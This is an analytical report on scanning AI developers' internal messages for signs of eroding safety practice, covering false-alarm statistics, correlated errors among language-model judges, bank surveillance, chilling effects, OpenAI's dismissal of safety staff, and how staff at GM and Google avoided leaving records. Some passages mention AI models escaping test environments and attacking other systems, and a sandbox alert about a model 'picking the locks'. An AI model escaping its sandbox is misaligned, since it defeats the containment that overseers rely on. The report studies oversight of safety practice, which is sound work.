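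Another of their recommendations, which applies directly to the emails, is that companies record safety objections formally, answer them in writing, and pass them up through people who are not under pressure to ship. Under such a rule, the two employees' warning would have had a date, an owner and a written answer that somebody without that pressure had to read. Software could then find poor answers with much less guesswork, although a good reviewer might find them without software.

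### How much a few leaked messages can support

Everything known about the emails comes from an article that reporters wrote because something had gone wrong. The employees who talked to the reporters thought the company had ignored good advice. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other warnings executives received that spring, or how many of those were about dangers that never materialized. If staff complained about every rushed test, the two emails would look prophetic for the same reason Boisjoly's "catastrophe" did, and software would have flagged the other complaints too.

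Comparing OpenAI with a company that had no such incident would help, but there may be no suitable company. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models got out of test environments and attacked other systems. Comparing teams or periods within one company is more promising.

OpenAI may already have two warnings worth comparing. The earlier one changed nothing, by the employees' account. In September, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns. The messages around both decisions would show whether the people who raised the later concern wrote differently, or whether executives were just more willing to listen after a public scandal. Axios reported in August that several state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents. If those documents become available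 in full, including warnings that had no effect, they would make a much fairer test than two emails.

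## How many false alarms to expect

A detector's precision, the share of its flags that turn out to be real cases, depends on its sensitivity and specificity and on the base rate. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives the formula for medical tests from Bayes' theorem, and it works the same way for messages:

> precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

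The part before the division sign is the share of all messages that are real cases and get flagged. The part after it is that same share plus the share of all messages that are harmless but get flagged by mistake.

All the numbers in this example are assumed. A developer's staff write 200,000 messages a week, and 20 of them show real safety erosion, so the base rate is 0.01 percent. The detector has 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, which is generous given how often trained people disagree about such passages. It flags 18 of the 20 real cases, along with 1 percent of the other 199,980 messages, or about 2,000. Its precision is therefore 18 out of 2,018, or about 0.9 percent, and reviewers would read about 112 flagged messages for every real case they found.

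*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that precision falls as a condition gets rarer, while sensitivity and specificity stay roughly the same. The result therefore depends heavily on the guess of 20 real cases, the number with the least evidence behind it. With 200 real cases a week, precision would be about 8 percent, and with two it would be below 0.1 percent. No AI developer appears to have published an estimate.

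### Adding another reader

One remedy is to have a second reader check every flagged message and keep only the flags that both readers agree on. If the second reader is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first reader's, it would keep about 16 of the 18 true flags but only about 20 of the 2,000 false ones. Precision would rise to 45 percent.

Nearly all of that improvement comes from assuming that the two readers make unrelated mistakes. If both are language models, they probably learned from similar text, and a joke that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge whether one statement followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less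 than one expected if their errors had been independent. The nine votes contained about as much information as two independent votes.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) covers a task closer to this one, checking text against written criteria, and compares language models with Jev, a much cheaper model that gives only probabilities. When Jev was highly confident but wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. Sending Jev's uncertain answers to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single model.

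Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two readers make the same false positive. If each wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages, they will both flag this share of them:

> 0.01² + correlation × 0.01 × 0.99

In the paper's tests, the correlation between two models' written answers averaged 0.25. The table shows the formula's results for the 200,000 messages, assuming the readers' misses are as strongly correlated as their false flags.

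| Readings | True flags | False flags | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 18 | 2,000 | 0.9% |
| Two, unrelated errors | 16 | 20 | 45% |
| Two, correlation 0.05 | 16 | 119 | 12% |
| Two, correlation 0.25 | 17 | 515 | 3% |
| Two, correlation 0.39 | 17 | 792 | 2% |

Even a correlation of 0.05 between the two readers' errors removes most of the gain. At 0.25, when one reader wrongly flags a message, the other does the same about 26 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. The correlations were measured on tasks where models were wrong far more than 1 percent of the time, so they may not apply exactly here. But the measured correlations would have to be off by a very large factor for the 45 percent to be realistic.

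Choosing models from different families should help somewhat. It hardly reduced shared errors in Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, but their readers made so many mistakes that much of the overlap was coincidence. When false flags are rare, correlation causes nearly all of the overlap. In one of Gorbett's comparisons, which used classifiers that read the models' internal activity, switching families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The same change would cut the false flags in the example from about 730 to 530. Choosing a more accurate model is less certain to help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models.

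A person's mistakes would probably differ more from the model's, particularly if that person can read the whole thread and ask the team what happened. On Kohli's measure of independent votes, human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8, while the nine models scored between about 2.2 and 2.5. Some of that advantage might disappear if the person read the model's explanation before forming an opinion.

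### Scoring companies instead of messages

Real cases are less rare if the detector judges a whole company over three months. Suppose it covers five AI developers, or 20 company-quarters a year, and two of these precede a serious event. With 80 percent sensitivity and specificity, the detector would raise 1.6 true alarms and 3.6 false ones in an average year. Its precision would be 31 percent, far higher than that of the detector for single messages, even though it is less accurate than that detector.

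A board could use a signal like that, because an alarm would raise the estimated chance of a serious event from 10 percent to 31 percent, and its absence would lower the chance to about 3 percent. Some false alarms would still correctly identify safety erosion, as a flag on NASA's October 2002 slide would have.

The trouble is that nobody could confirm the 80 percent. *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives a standard formula for the number of cases needed to measure sensitivity to within a chosen margin. For a margin of 10 percentage points and the usual 95 percent confidence, the calculation is:

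> 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 62 events

At two events a year, it would take 31 years to measure how often the detector misses a real event, and by then the companies, their models and the way their staff write would be very different. Measuring specificity would also take about 62 cases, but these would be quiet quarters. There are 18 of those a year, so a company could learn how often the detector raises false alarms within about three and a half years.

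Testing the method on past events is quicker, but a small number of events limits what the test can show. Suppose a method catches all five events in a test. A method that misses 45 percent of events would still catch five in a row about one time in 20, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. The 95 percent upper bound on the true miss rate is therefore about 45 percent. It would take 29 consecutive successes to lower that bound to 10 percent.

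Even this calculation assumes that nobody used the five events to build the method, so the accidents behind the eight signs wouldn't count.

### Harmless messages that match the signs

At the invented company, an engineer might respond to another sandbox alert with "Oh good, it's picking the locks again." A model could mark this as a renamed anomaly, and it might be right. People sometimes joke about a problem because they have stopped expecting anyone to fix it, but they also joke about problems they are working hard to fix, and the sentence alone doesn't show which is happening.

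Healthy argument can look like a shift in the burden of proof. A good safety reviewer asks colleagues for evidence of a danger and asks the release manager for evidence that the model is safe. Software that reads only the exchange with the colleague will detect an objector being told to prove harm. To judge that exchange fairly, the software would have to check whether the reviewer is equally demanding of people who want to go ahead.

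Quoted text increases the number of flags. Email replies often include the earlier messages, so one engineer's careless sentence could produce a dozen flags as people discuss it. Exact copies are easy to remove, but it is harder to recognize a safety policy that quotes the excuses it forbids, or a training talk on the Challenger disaster that repeats the phrase "acceptable risk". Staff at AI developers also write fictional scenarios to test models and paste the models' answers into chat. A test about an employee who hides a safety failure would contain several signs of safety erosion even if no one at the company had done anything wrong.

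Incident reviews may produce the most false alarms. An honest review describes skipped tests, unanswered questions and dismissed alerts, so it could match most of the warning signs on the list, while a vague one might match only the sign for soft wording. Excluding reviews would remove many false alarms, but it would also hide a company's habit of writing vague reviews. A better rule is to date each flag by when the lapse happened, not when the document was written, and to count each lapse only once.

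Banks have similar problems with context. A-Team Insight's *New White Paper* reports that their keyword systems often flag a single message even when the surrounding conversation is plainly harmless. Some firms also choose keywords carelessly. Vigilant (2024), a compliance consultancy, describes an enforcement case against a financial firm that had used its own name as a keyword, even though its name appeared in almost every email.

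### When the most open team scores worst

Flag counts can also rank teams in the wrong order. Suppose Team A has four safety lapses in a month and someone writes a message about each of them. Team B has eight lapses but writes about only two. Both teams send 1,000 messages, and the detector has the same 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity as before. Team A receives about 3.6 true flags and Team B about 1.8, and each gets about ten false ones. Team A scores worse, although it had half as many lapses.

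Dividing by the number of messages doesn't help, since both teams wrote equally often. Improving the detector makes the comparison worse. A detector with no errors would flag Team A four times and Team B twice, because Team B never wrote about six of its lapses.

A manager who ranked teams by their flags would therefore send investigators to the people who were already reporting their problems. Looking at what happened after each flag would be fairer. If Team A investigated all four lapses and fixed them, its messages are evidence of good practice. The manager would still need to check a team with very few flags against test logs, waiver dates or other records that don't depend on whether its members write about problems.

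### What banks have found

Banks have read staff messages on a large scale for years, mostly to catch insider dealing and market manipulation. A-Team Insight describes interviews at 16 financial firms, commissioned by Saifr, which sells AI surveillance products. The firms consistently reported false positive rates above 90 percent, with many in the high 90s and some at 99 percent. (Banks use "false positive rate" for the share of alerts that are false, so 99 percent means a precision of 1 percent.) Reviewers and managers spent 40 to 60 percent of their time on alerts that turned out to be false.

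One large bank scanned about 5.5 million messages a day and generated alerts on 0.1 percent of them, or about 5,500. Even if every alert was false, the system's specificity was about 99.9 percent or better. At 99.9 percent specificity, a detector would produce only about 200 false flags in the example with 200,000 messages. If it still caught 18 of the 20 real cases, its precision would be about 8 percent. But the bank's figures don't show how many real cases its system missed, and a system can reach very high specificity by flagging almost nothing.

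The most impressive result in the interviews has the same gap. One firm cut its alerts by 98 percent, from about 900,000 to 16,000, by tuning a large language model. That would be excellent if the remaining alerts still included nearly all the real misconduct, but A-Team Insight gives no figure for the share they included.

FINRA, which oversees US brokerages, fined Raymond James $2 million in 2017 over its email supervision. It found that the firm had focused on reducing false positives instead of making sure its keyword system identified problematic emails. The firm also had too few people reviewing flagged emails, even as the volume increased.

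More recent figures suggest the burden is still heavy. In 1LoD's *The 2026 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2026), 93 percent of firms rated the volume of false positives as a medium or high challenge. One global bank estimated that an institution like itself might see 650,000 alerts a year from electronic messages, yet 80 percent of firms had 20 or fewer people reviewing such alerts each day. If 20 people split that many alerts equally, each would have about 140 to review per working day, with less than four minutes for each. In practice, software filters out many alerts before anyone reads them.

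Reducing false positives from 99 percent of alerts to 95 percent helps more than it sounds, because reviewers then read 20 alerts for each real case instead of 100. A head of trade surveillance told 1LoD that the industry was still trying to make that reduction, but doubted the value of doing so.

*Monitoring FICC markets and the impact of machine learning* (Ghose, 2020) summarizes the UK Financial Conduct Authority's view of why banks had so many false positives and reported so few suspicious trades. Part of the reason was that firms relied too much on vendors' standard settings and treated a regulation's list of indicators as complete. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by treating the eight signs as a complete list.

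Banks now also use message surveillance to look for signs of a bad workplace culture, which is closer to safety erosion. The share doing so rose from 59 percent in 2024 to 89 percent in 2026. In 2024, some surveillance heads resisted this, partly because they expected more false positives. 1LoD doesn't report separate results for culture alerts, which would be more relevant to AI developers than figures on insider dealing.

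### Can reviewers live with low precision?

Defenders of such a system can reply that a flag only prompts someone to look, which is a small burden compared with a serious accident. Medicine makes a similar trade when missing a case would do serious harm. *Optimization of Case Definitions for Sensitivity as a Preventive Strategy* models a deliberately broad rule that counts a person as a possible HIV case if either a test or symptoms point to infection. Applied to the 200,000 messages, a rule that accepts a flag from either of two independent readers would catch nearly all of the 20 real cases, but it would also produce about 4,000 false flags a week.

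Whether this is affordable depends mostly on how long people spend on each flag, because the software is cheap. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, about 5,000 judgments cost 6 cents with Jev and about $20 with the most expensive of the main language models. Checking 200,000 messages a week for eight signs takes 1.6 million judgments, which would cost between about $20 and $6,500 a week at those rates if the messages were similar in length to the test texts.

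The single reading produces 2,018 flags a week. If human reviewers spend five minutes on each flag and cost $100 an hour, review would take 168 hours a week, or about four full-time people, and cost roughly $17,000. That is about $930 for each real case found, which a large AI developer could easily afford.

Five minutes per flag is enough to dismiss a joke, but finding out whether anyone answered a safety question in a meeting takes longer. At 30 minutes per flag, the work would need 25 people and cost about $5 million a year. Using another model to filter the flags would then be worthwhile even if precision reached only 3 percent. If the correlation between the models' errors were 0.25, about 530 flags would remain and seven reviewers could handle them, but the filter would also discard one or two of the real cases.

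Bank surveillance teams are much larger when they cover everything, including trades and phone calls. In 1LoD's *The 2024 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2024), the average team had 130 people watching 11,840 employees, and 81 percent of the team reviewed alerts every day. 1LoD warned that monitoring additional employees who posed little risk would mostly add false positives. This is a reason for an AI developer to start with the teams that test and release models instead of reading everyone's messages.

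The reply about triage also depends on reviewers recognizing a real case when they reach it. Someone who has just dismissed 111 false flags may well dismiss the next one, even if it is real. If reviewers overlooked half of the real cases the software flagged, the system would find nine of the 20 a week instead of 18. OpenAI's alert of 27 June was correct, but staff still let the test continue.

The flags take up the time and patience of other staff as well as reviewers. Checking an unanswered concern properly means contacting the people in the thread. If even a tenth of the 2,000 false flags led to a question, about 200 conversations a week would begin with a mistaken suspicion, which could make staff less candid.

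## How people change what they write when it is monitored

Monitoring can have a chilling effect: staff who learn that software reads their messages may raise fewer concerns, or raise them less openly, because they expect someone to hold it against them. They may also game the monitoring by changing their wording or switching channels, so that the measure looks good while practice stays the same. Both responses usually make a company look safer than it is.

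Suppose a team raises 50 concerns about hazards in a quarter, and managers don't properly answer ten of them. The company then announces that it will scan messages for unanswered concerns. The next quarter, people raise only 35, mostly leaving out the ones they expect managers to dismiss, and three go unanswered. The unanswered share has fallen from 20 percent to 9 percent, although managers are no better at listening.

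### How people talk when they know there is a record

A close parallel to scanning staff messages comes from the US Federal Reserve. Staff had long recorded meetings of its interest-rate committee to help them write the minutes, but most members didn't know that transcripts survived. They found out in 1993, and the committee agreed to publish transcripts after five years. Researchers can therefore compare how members talked before and after they learned that outsiders would read their words.

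Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman once they knew their meeting transcripts would be published. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used text analysis to compare newer members, who had more of a reputation to build, with experienced ones. They found that publication made newer members prepare their arguments with more discipline but also conform more, and they judged that the discipline mattered more. For a safety detector, the conformity could easily matter more, because the detector relies on the lone engineer who objects.

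Studies outside the workplace have found similar effects. *Chilling Effects* (Jonathon Penney, 2016) reports that views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell by 20 to 30 percent, depending on the calculation, after newspapers revealed the extent of US internet surveillance in June 2013. The sudden drop is better evidence than a simple correlation, but Penney could not control who heard the news or what else changed that month. In an experiment with 255 people, described in *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of them that the government might be monitoring them. The reminder made people less willing to express an opinion they thought was unpopular, mainly if they considered surveillance necessary.

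Most research on monitoring at work measures stress and output, not speech. A 2022 meta-analysis by Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar found that electronic monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and almost zero with performance. These correlations are small, and many of the underlying studies are surveys that can't show whether monitoring caused the stress. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein reported a field experiment at a Chinese phone factory, where workers had been hiding their better methods from watching managers. Putting curtains around some production lines raised their output by 10 to 15 percent. The experiment shows that observation can make people conceal useful knowledge, but it didn't test whether they also conceal warnings.

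People don't necessarily stay silent when they are recorded. Pilots know that a cockpit recorder is running, and the crews that Noort and colleagues studied still nearly always spoke up about hazards. But their own lives were at stake, and investigators normally play the recordings only after an accident, so the finding may not apply to an engineer whose manager receives a weekly report on the team's messages.

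Long's *Linguistic Non-Intelligence with Safety Non-Experts* attacks the scoring of construction crews' safety talks, which Nelson and Pettinger promote. He argues that "all conversation ceases" once workers know that people with power over them will interpret the scores. He has no data for this, and he sells training in a rival approach. The Federal Reserve's committee kept talking, so a loss of dissent is more likely than silence, and it's harder to notice.

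No study seems to have measured whether staff raise fewer safety concerns after their employer starts analyzing messages for safety. Developers therefore can't assume that the effect is small, even though critics can't quantify it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was its technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

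A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and to work in ways that had been normal until then. They argued that if conduct that was acceptable one month could get someone fired the next, everyone would be "left guessing where the line is". They asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

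The table gives the reasons that each of them reports hearing from OpenAI, and their replies.

| Person | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the policies during the investigation |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it |
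| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal. She reported opening the email within minutes |

OpenAI, by contrast, said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also said that each of the three broke its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company agreed with the three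 researchers' recommendations and does not fire people for raising concerns. But OpenAI has not published the specific violations.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI suspected that the researchers had leaked model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The three deny sharing confidential information. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman to ask what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone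 else for raising safety concerns.

The public evidence doesn't settle why OpenAI fired them. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, treats the case as proof that self-policing fails, because OpenAI had just promised to share information with evaluators. All three writers help whistleblowers, and they had no more access to OpenAI's evidence than other outsiders. A company can welcome evaluators and still have good reason to fire someone who gives them a secret design, and the two sides dispute whether this happened.

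OpenAI's motive for the dismissals matters less to whether the remaining staff speak freely than to whether the dismissals were fair. Those staff can't see the evidence, so even if OpenAI is right about every violation, a cautious engineer could reasonably decide to say less to outsiders, and perhaps to put less in writing. But the claim that colleagues are afraid comes from three people who had just lost their jobs, and they give no figures. OpenAI could test this claim by comparing how many concerns staff raised through internal channels before and after the dismissals. A drop would be only weak evidence of fear, since the number of hazards may also have changed.

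### Searching staff messages for leakers

OpenAI had reportedly already used a model to read staff messages. Palazzolo reported in *Source* (The Information, February 2026) that the company's security staff used a custom version of ChatGPT with access to Slack, email and documents. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team gave the model the text of news articles about the company's internal affairs. The model then searched for files and channels containing the same information and listed who had access to them. The report relies on one unnamed source, and it is unclear whether the tool ever caught anyone. No public account appears to connect it with the three dismissals.

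A detector of safety erosion would need almost the same machinery as a system for finding leakers. Both index messages and documents and return passages that match a description. A leak investigator supplies a published article to find out who could have seen the matching files, while a safety reviewer supplies the definition of an unanswered concern to find threads that contain one. A security team with access to the safety system could use it to search for leakers right away. It could also search for everyone who had complained about testing and treat them as suspects the next time a complaint reached a newspaper.

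Companies have reasons to look for leaks. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, and *OpenAI's Hidden Recorder Case* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how AI helped investigators in that case. A leak of a powerful model's design may also create a safety problem. Banning leak investigations would therefore be unrealistic. A safety program can more plausibly promise that its own index, queries and results are closed to leak investigators.

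Staff would still have to believe the promise. They can't inspect the permissions on an internal database or tell apart two systems that read the same Slack channels.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, protects some employees who report dangers at AI developers. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers or colleagues with authority to investigate, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, according to the California Legislature's summary of the law. The permitted recipients don't include METR, Redwood Research or newspapers, so an employee who confides in one of them can't count on this protection.

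*California § 1107* (2025), part of the state's Labor Code, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The text published by Counsel Stack requires reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from such a risk, or that the developer has violated the state's AI safety law. Most signs of safety erosion would fall far short of the first condition. For example, an engineer who sees a manager postpone a test for the second time does not yet have a specific danger to report.

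The second condition may be more useful. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that employees can report a large developer for failing to follow its published safety framework or for making materially false statements about it. If the company promised to run the postponed test, the engineer's report may be protected.

Late changes to the bill narrowed who has these rights. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that a California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors, who often outnumber employees in the industry. Contractors generated the exchanges on Anthropic's rating platforms during the 11 months when the bioweapon filters were off, and the law's special protection would not have covered any who noticed. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz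 and Koch are more hopeful that the state could make up for some of the law's weaknesses through how it interprets the law.

Even a covered employee has to show that the employer retaliated. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a senior OpenAI safety executive in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The company fired her in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. The three writers argue that almost nobody could prove which account is true, and they want Congress to write a broader federal law. Neither SB 53 nor such a law would stop an employer from reading staff messages.

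European law restricts how employers read staff messages. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to collect personal data for stated purposes and not to reuse it in incompatible ways. A developer that told its European staff it was scanning messages for signs of safety erosion could not simply hand the results to leak investigators, though it could try to justify both purposes from the start. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), which concerned an employer that read an engineer's chat messages, the European Court of Human Rights held that national courts should check whether the employer gave notice, how far the monitoring went, and whether something less intrusive would have worked. In Germany, staff-elected works councils also have a say over technology that can monitor employees' behavior.

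These rules cover only some of the people in a typical thread at a US developer. But a thread between the San Francisco and Dublin offices contains European employees' data, so a company might find it simpler to apply the stricter rules to everyone.

### The words General Motors told engineers to avoid

General Motors (GM) gave its engineers a list of words to avoid, which became public through a safety investigation. An ignition switch in several of its models could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. In May 2014 the company signed a consent order with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car-safety regulator, and paid a $35 million penalty for reporting the defect late.

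The order describes a 2008 GM presentation on how employees should write about problems with cars. It listed about 70 words and phrases to avoid. Some were lurid, such as "deathtrap" and "rolling sarcophagus", and one was "Challenger". Others were ordinary engineering words, including "defect", "dangerous", "failed" and "safety". GM suggested "issue", "condition" or "matter" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

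Part of this advice has some merit. Calling a car a "rolling sarcophagus" does not tell anyone what is wrong with it, and "does not perform to design" can at least start a precise description. But a reader who searched for "defect" or "safety" would have missed reports by the staff who followed the training most closely. The advice also made it harder for readers inside GM to tell a dangerous fault from an annoying one.

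The presentation can't explain the delay by itself, because GM's engineers had classified the switch as a matter of customer convenience several years before 2008. Anton Valukas, a lawyer who investigated for GM's board, found that staff were already avoiding certain words in 2005, when they kept "stall" out of a service bulletin about the switch because it might attract the regulator's attention. He also found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any, though nobody could identify a lawyer who had given that instruction.

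The two practices leave different evidence. When people swap one word for another, the bulletin survives, and a reader can compare it with warranty claims in which drivers said their engines had stalled. A word list also changes the wording of many teams abruptly, which software could detect if it had measured GM's vocabulary before 2008. Software that started later would have used the mild wording as its baseline. When people take no notes, there may be nothing to compare except the attendance list and the decision.

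### Google's deleted chats and privileged emails

The evidence about Google comes from antitrust cases, so it concerns competition rather than safety, but judges examined in detail how its staff had learned to write. Google's internal chat deleted messages after 24 hours when history was off. During litigation, Google left employees to decide which chats were relevant and to turn history on for those. It changed this in February 2023, after its opponents complained in court.

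Judge James Donato, who heard the game company Epic's case against Google, held hearings on the missing chats. The evidence included messages in which employees warned one another that chat history was on. He found in March 2023 that Google had intended to keep evidence out of the litigation, and he later told jurors they could assume the deleted chats would have hurt Google's case. The jury found against Google that December.

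Google also gave staff training called "Communicate with Care". In his August 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, Judge Amit Mehta described how the company taught employees to make a sensitive email privileged, so that opponents in court could not demand to see it, by addressing it to a lawyer, marking it "attorney/client privileged" and asking the lawyer a question. Google's outside counsel at first withheld tens of thousands of documents as privileged, but handed them over after a second review found that they weren't. In other training, Google told staff to avoid terms such as "market share" and "network effects".

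Mehta concluded that Google had trained its employees, "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". He declined to punish the company because he had ruled against it on other evidence anyway, but he warned that it might not be so lucky next time.

The deleted chats were permanently lost. The marked emails survived, and the label itself became evidence, because it is easy to spot a lawyer who is copied on thousands of messages but hardly ever answers. Word avoidance caused a partial loss. Mehta could still work out that Google dominated the market from figures that didn't depend on how employees described it, but he could not recover what employees would otherwise have written.

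### How staff at an AI developer could avoid detection

Staff at an AI developer could use the same routes, and a few that GM's engineers did not have. The table covers the most likely ones.

| Route | What the record loses | What may remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calling instead of writing | The argument and most objections | Calendar entries, call logs, and a decision with no discussion before it |
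| Chats that delete themselves | The wording, and often any sign of the exchange | Retention settings, and remarks about whether history is on |
| Private apps on personal phones | Everything | Usually nothing on company systems |
| Marking text as privileged | Outside reviewers' access | The text, the label and the lawyer's missing reply |
| Asking a model to rewrite a message | Blunt wording | Prompts and first drafts, if the company keeps them |
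| Using approved vocabulary | The words that software looks for | Training slides, and new phrases that appear everywhere at once |

A reviewer can learn from traces of this kind that people have moved a discussion, but seldom what they said. Suppose a team approves 20 model releases a year. In the first year, people write about 40 messages before each approval. In the second, they write about six, and the number of calls doubles. The team may be hiding its arguments from the monitoring software, or it may have hired someone in the same building who prefers to talk. The reviewer should ask to attend some of the calls.

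Frightened people, like people with something to hide, would choose the channels that leave the fewest records. A manager might use disappearing messages to keep a shortcut secret, and an engineer might use them out of fear of reporting it. Many people also turn the feature on by habit. If a company inspects personal phones to find out why employees use it, it will push the frightened ones further away.

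Actions are harder to disguise than wording. A manager who wants to avoid being flagged for renewing a waiver can let it expire or get new evidence before renewing it, and the flag is meant to encourage both. The only other way to avoid the flag is to skip the test without asking for a waiver, and comparing the required tests with the completed ones would reveal this.

### Proposed remedies

Reporting only totals for large groups could reassure staff, because no manager would see who wrote what. However, a manager would learn almost nothing from the totals if the detector were as imprecise as the one in the earlier example. That detector raised 2,018 flags a week, of which 18 were real. If the number of real cases doubled, it would raise about 18 more flags, but the number of false flags would typically vary by about 45 from week to week by chance alone. Over 13 weeks, there would be about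 234 extra real flags and a typical chance variation of about 160, and these figures are still too close to support a conclusion.

Someone therefore has to read the flagged passages and discard the false positives before anyone counts the rest, and that person sees names and complaints. In small groups, totals can also identify people. If a team of eight has three confirmed cases a month, but none in the month when one member is on leave, the rest of the team will conclude that the absent member wrote the flagged passages.

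An outside organization could do the reading, as in US aviation. The FAA, which can suspend pilots' licenses, first set up a program for pilots to report safety problems directly to it. Pilots did not trust their regulator, so NASA took over in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA does not use them to punish pilots unless they concern crimes or accidents. The program has lasted half a century, which is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes to an organization they trust.

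But pilots choose what to send to NASA, while an AI developer's staff would have no choice about what the software reads. The outside holder would also depend on the developer for access. OpenAI's current assessors can't read Slack, according to one critic of the program. And although a holder can protect the messages it has, it can't protect the employee who explains them. Korbak says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, and METR could do nothing about that.

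A third remedy is the FAA's promise not to punish. By OpenAI's account, a ban on disciplining people for raising safety concerns would not have prevented the dismissals, because OpenAI says it acted over the handling of information. An effective ban would have to stop anyone from using a message found by the safety system in any disciplinary case, including one about leaks. Companies would want an exception for crimes, but it would need to be narrow, since a company may describe the sharing of a confidential document as theft.

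A manager could get around even a broad ban. After learning of a message through the safety system, the manager could ask the security team to search for it separately, and then cite only the second search. Logging every search and letting the outside holder inspect the log would make this riskier for the manager. Without such a log, staff would have to trust the people they are worried about to follow the ban.

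A developer's internal rules cannot bind a court, and a plaintiff's lawyer would ask first for a database of confirmed lapses. The companies' lawyers know this and may well insist on running the whole program under legal privilege, which would prevent the outside holder from publishing its findings. A developer could agree in advance to release confirmed counts and a description of each lapse, but it would be accepting a legal risk that GM and Google trained their staff to avoid.

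The last remedy, keeping the list of signs secret, would not stop people from writing around it for long. The eight signs come from public accident reports, and the first engineer a reviewer questions will know which message prompted the questions. Employers would also have to tell European staff that the monitoring exists and what it is for. Secrecy would also make chilling worse, because people who don't know what triggers a flag have reason to be careful about everything. The fired researchers complained about "guessing where the line is" at OpenAI.

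Publishing most of the list and holding back a few signs would work better. Staff would know that the system looks for unanswered questions and renewed waivers, not for anger or jokes. If the published signs became rarer while the others stayed as common, reviewers would have reason to suspect gaming. The comparison could not detect chilling, because people who have stopped writing about a hazard produce neither kind of sign. Finding them would require comparing the messages with test logs and incident counts, or asking staff in confidence what they no longer put in writing.

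## How to run a trial and judge its result

No AI developer appears to have published a trial of this kind, so a company running one must make most of the choices itself. It should make them before anyone sees a result, because people who know the result can nearly always find a threshold that makes the software look good.

### Six choices before the first flag

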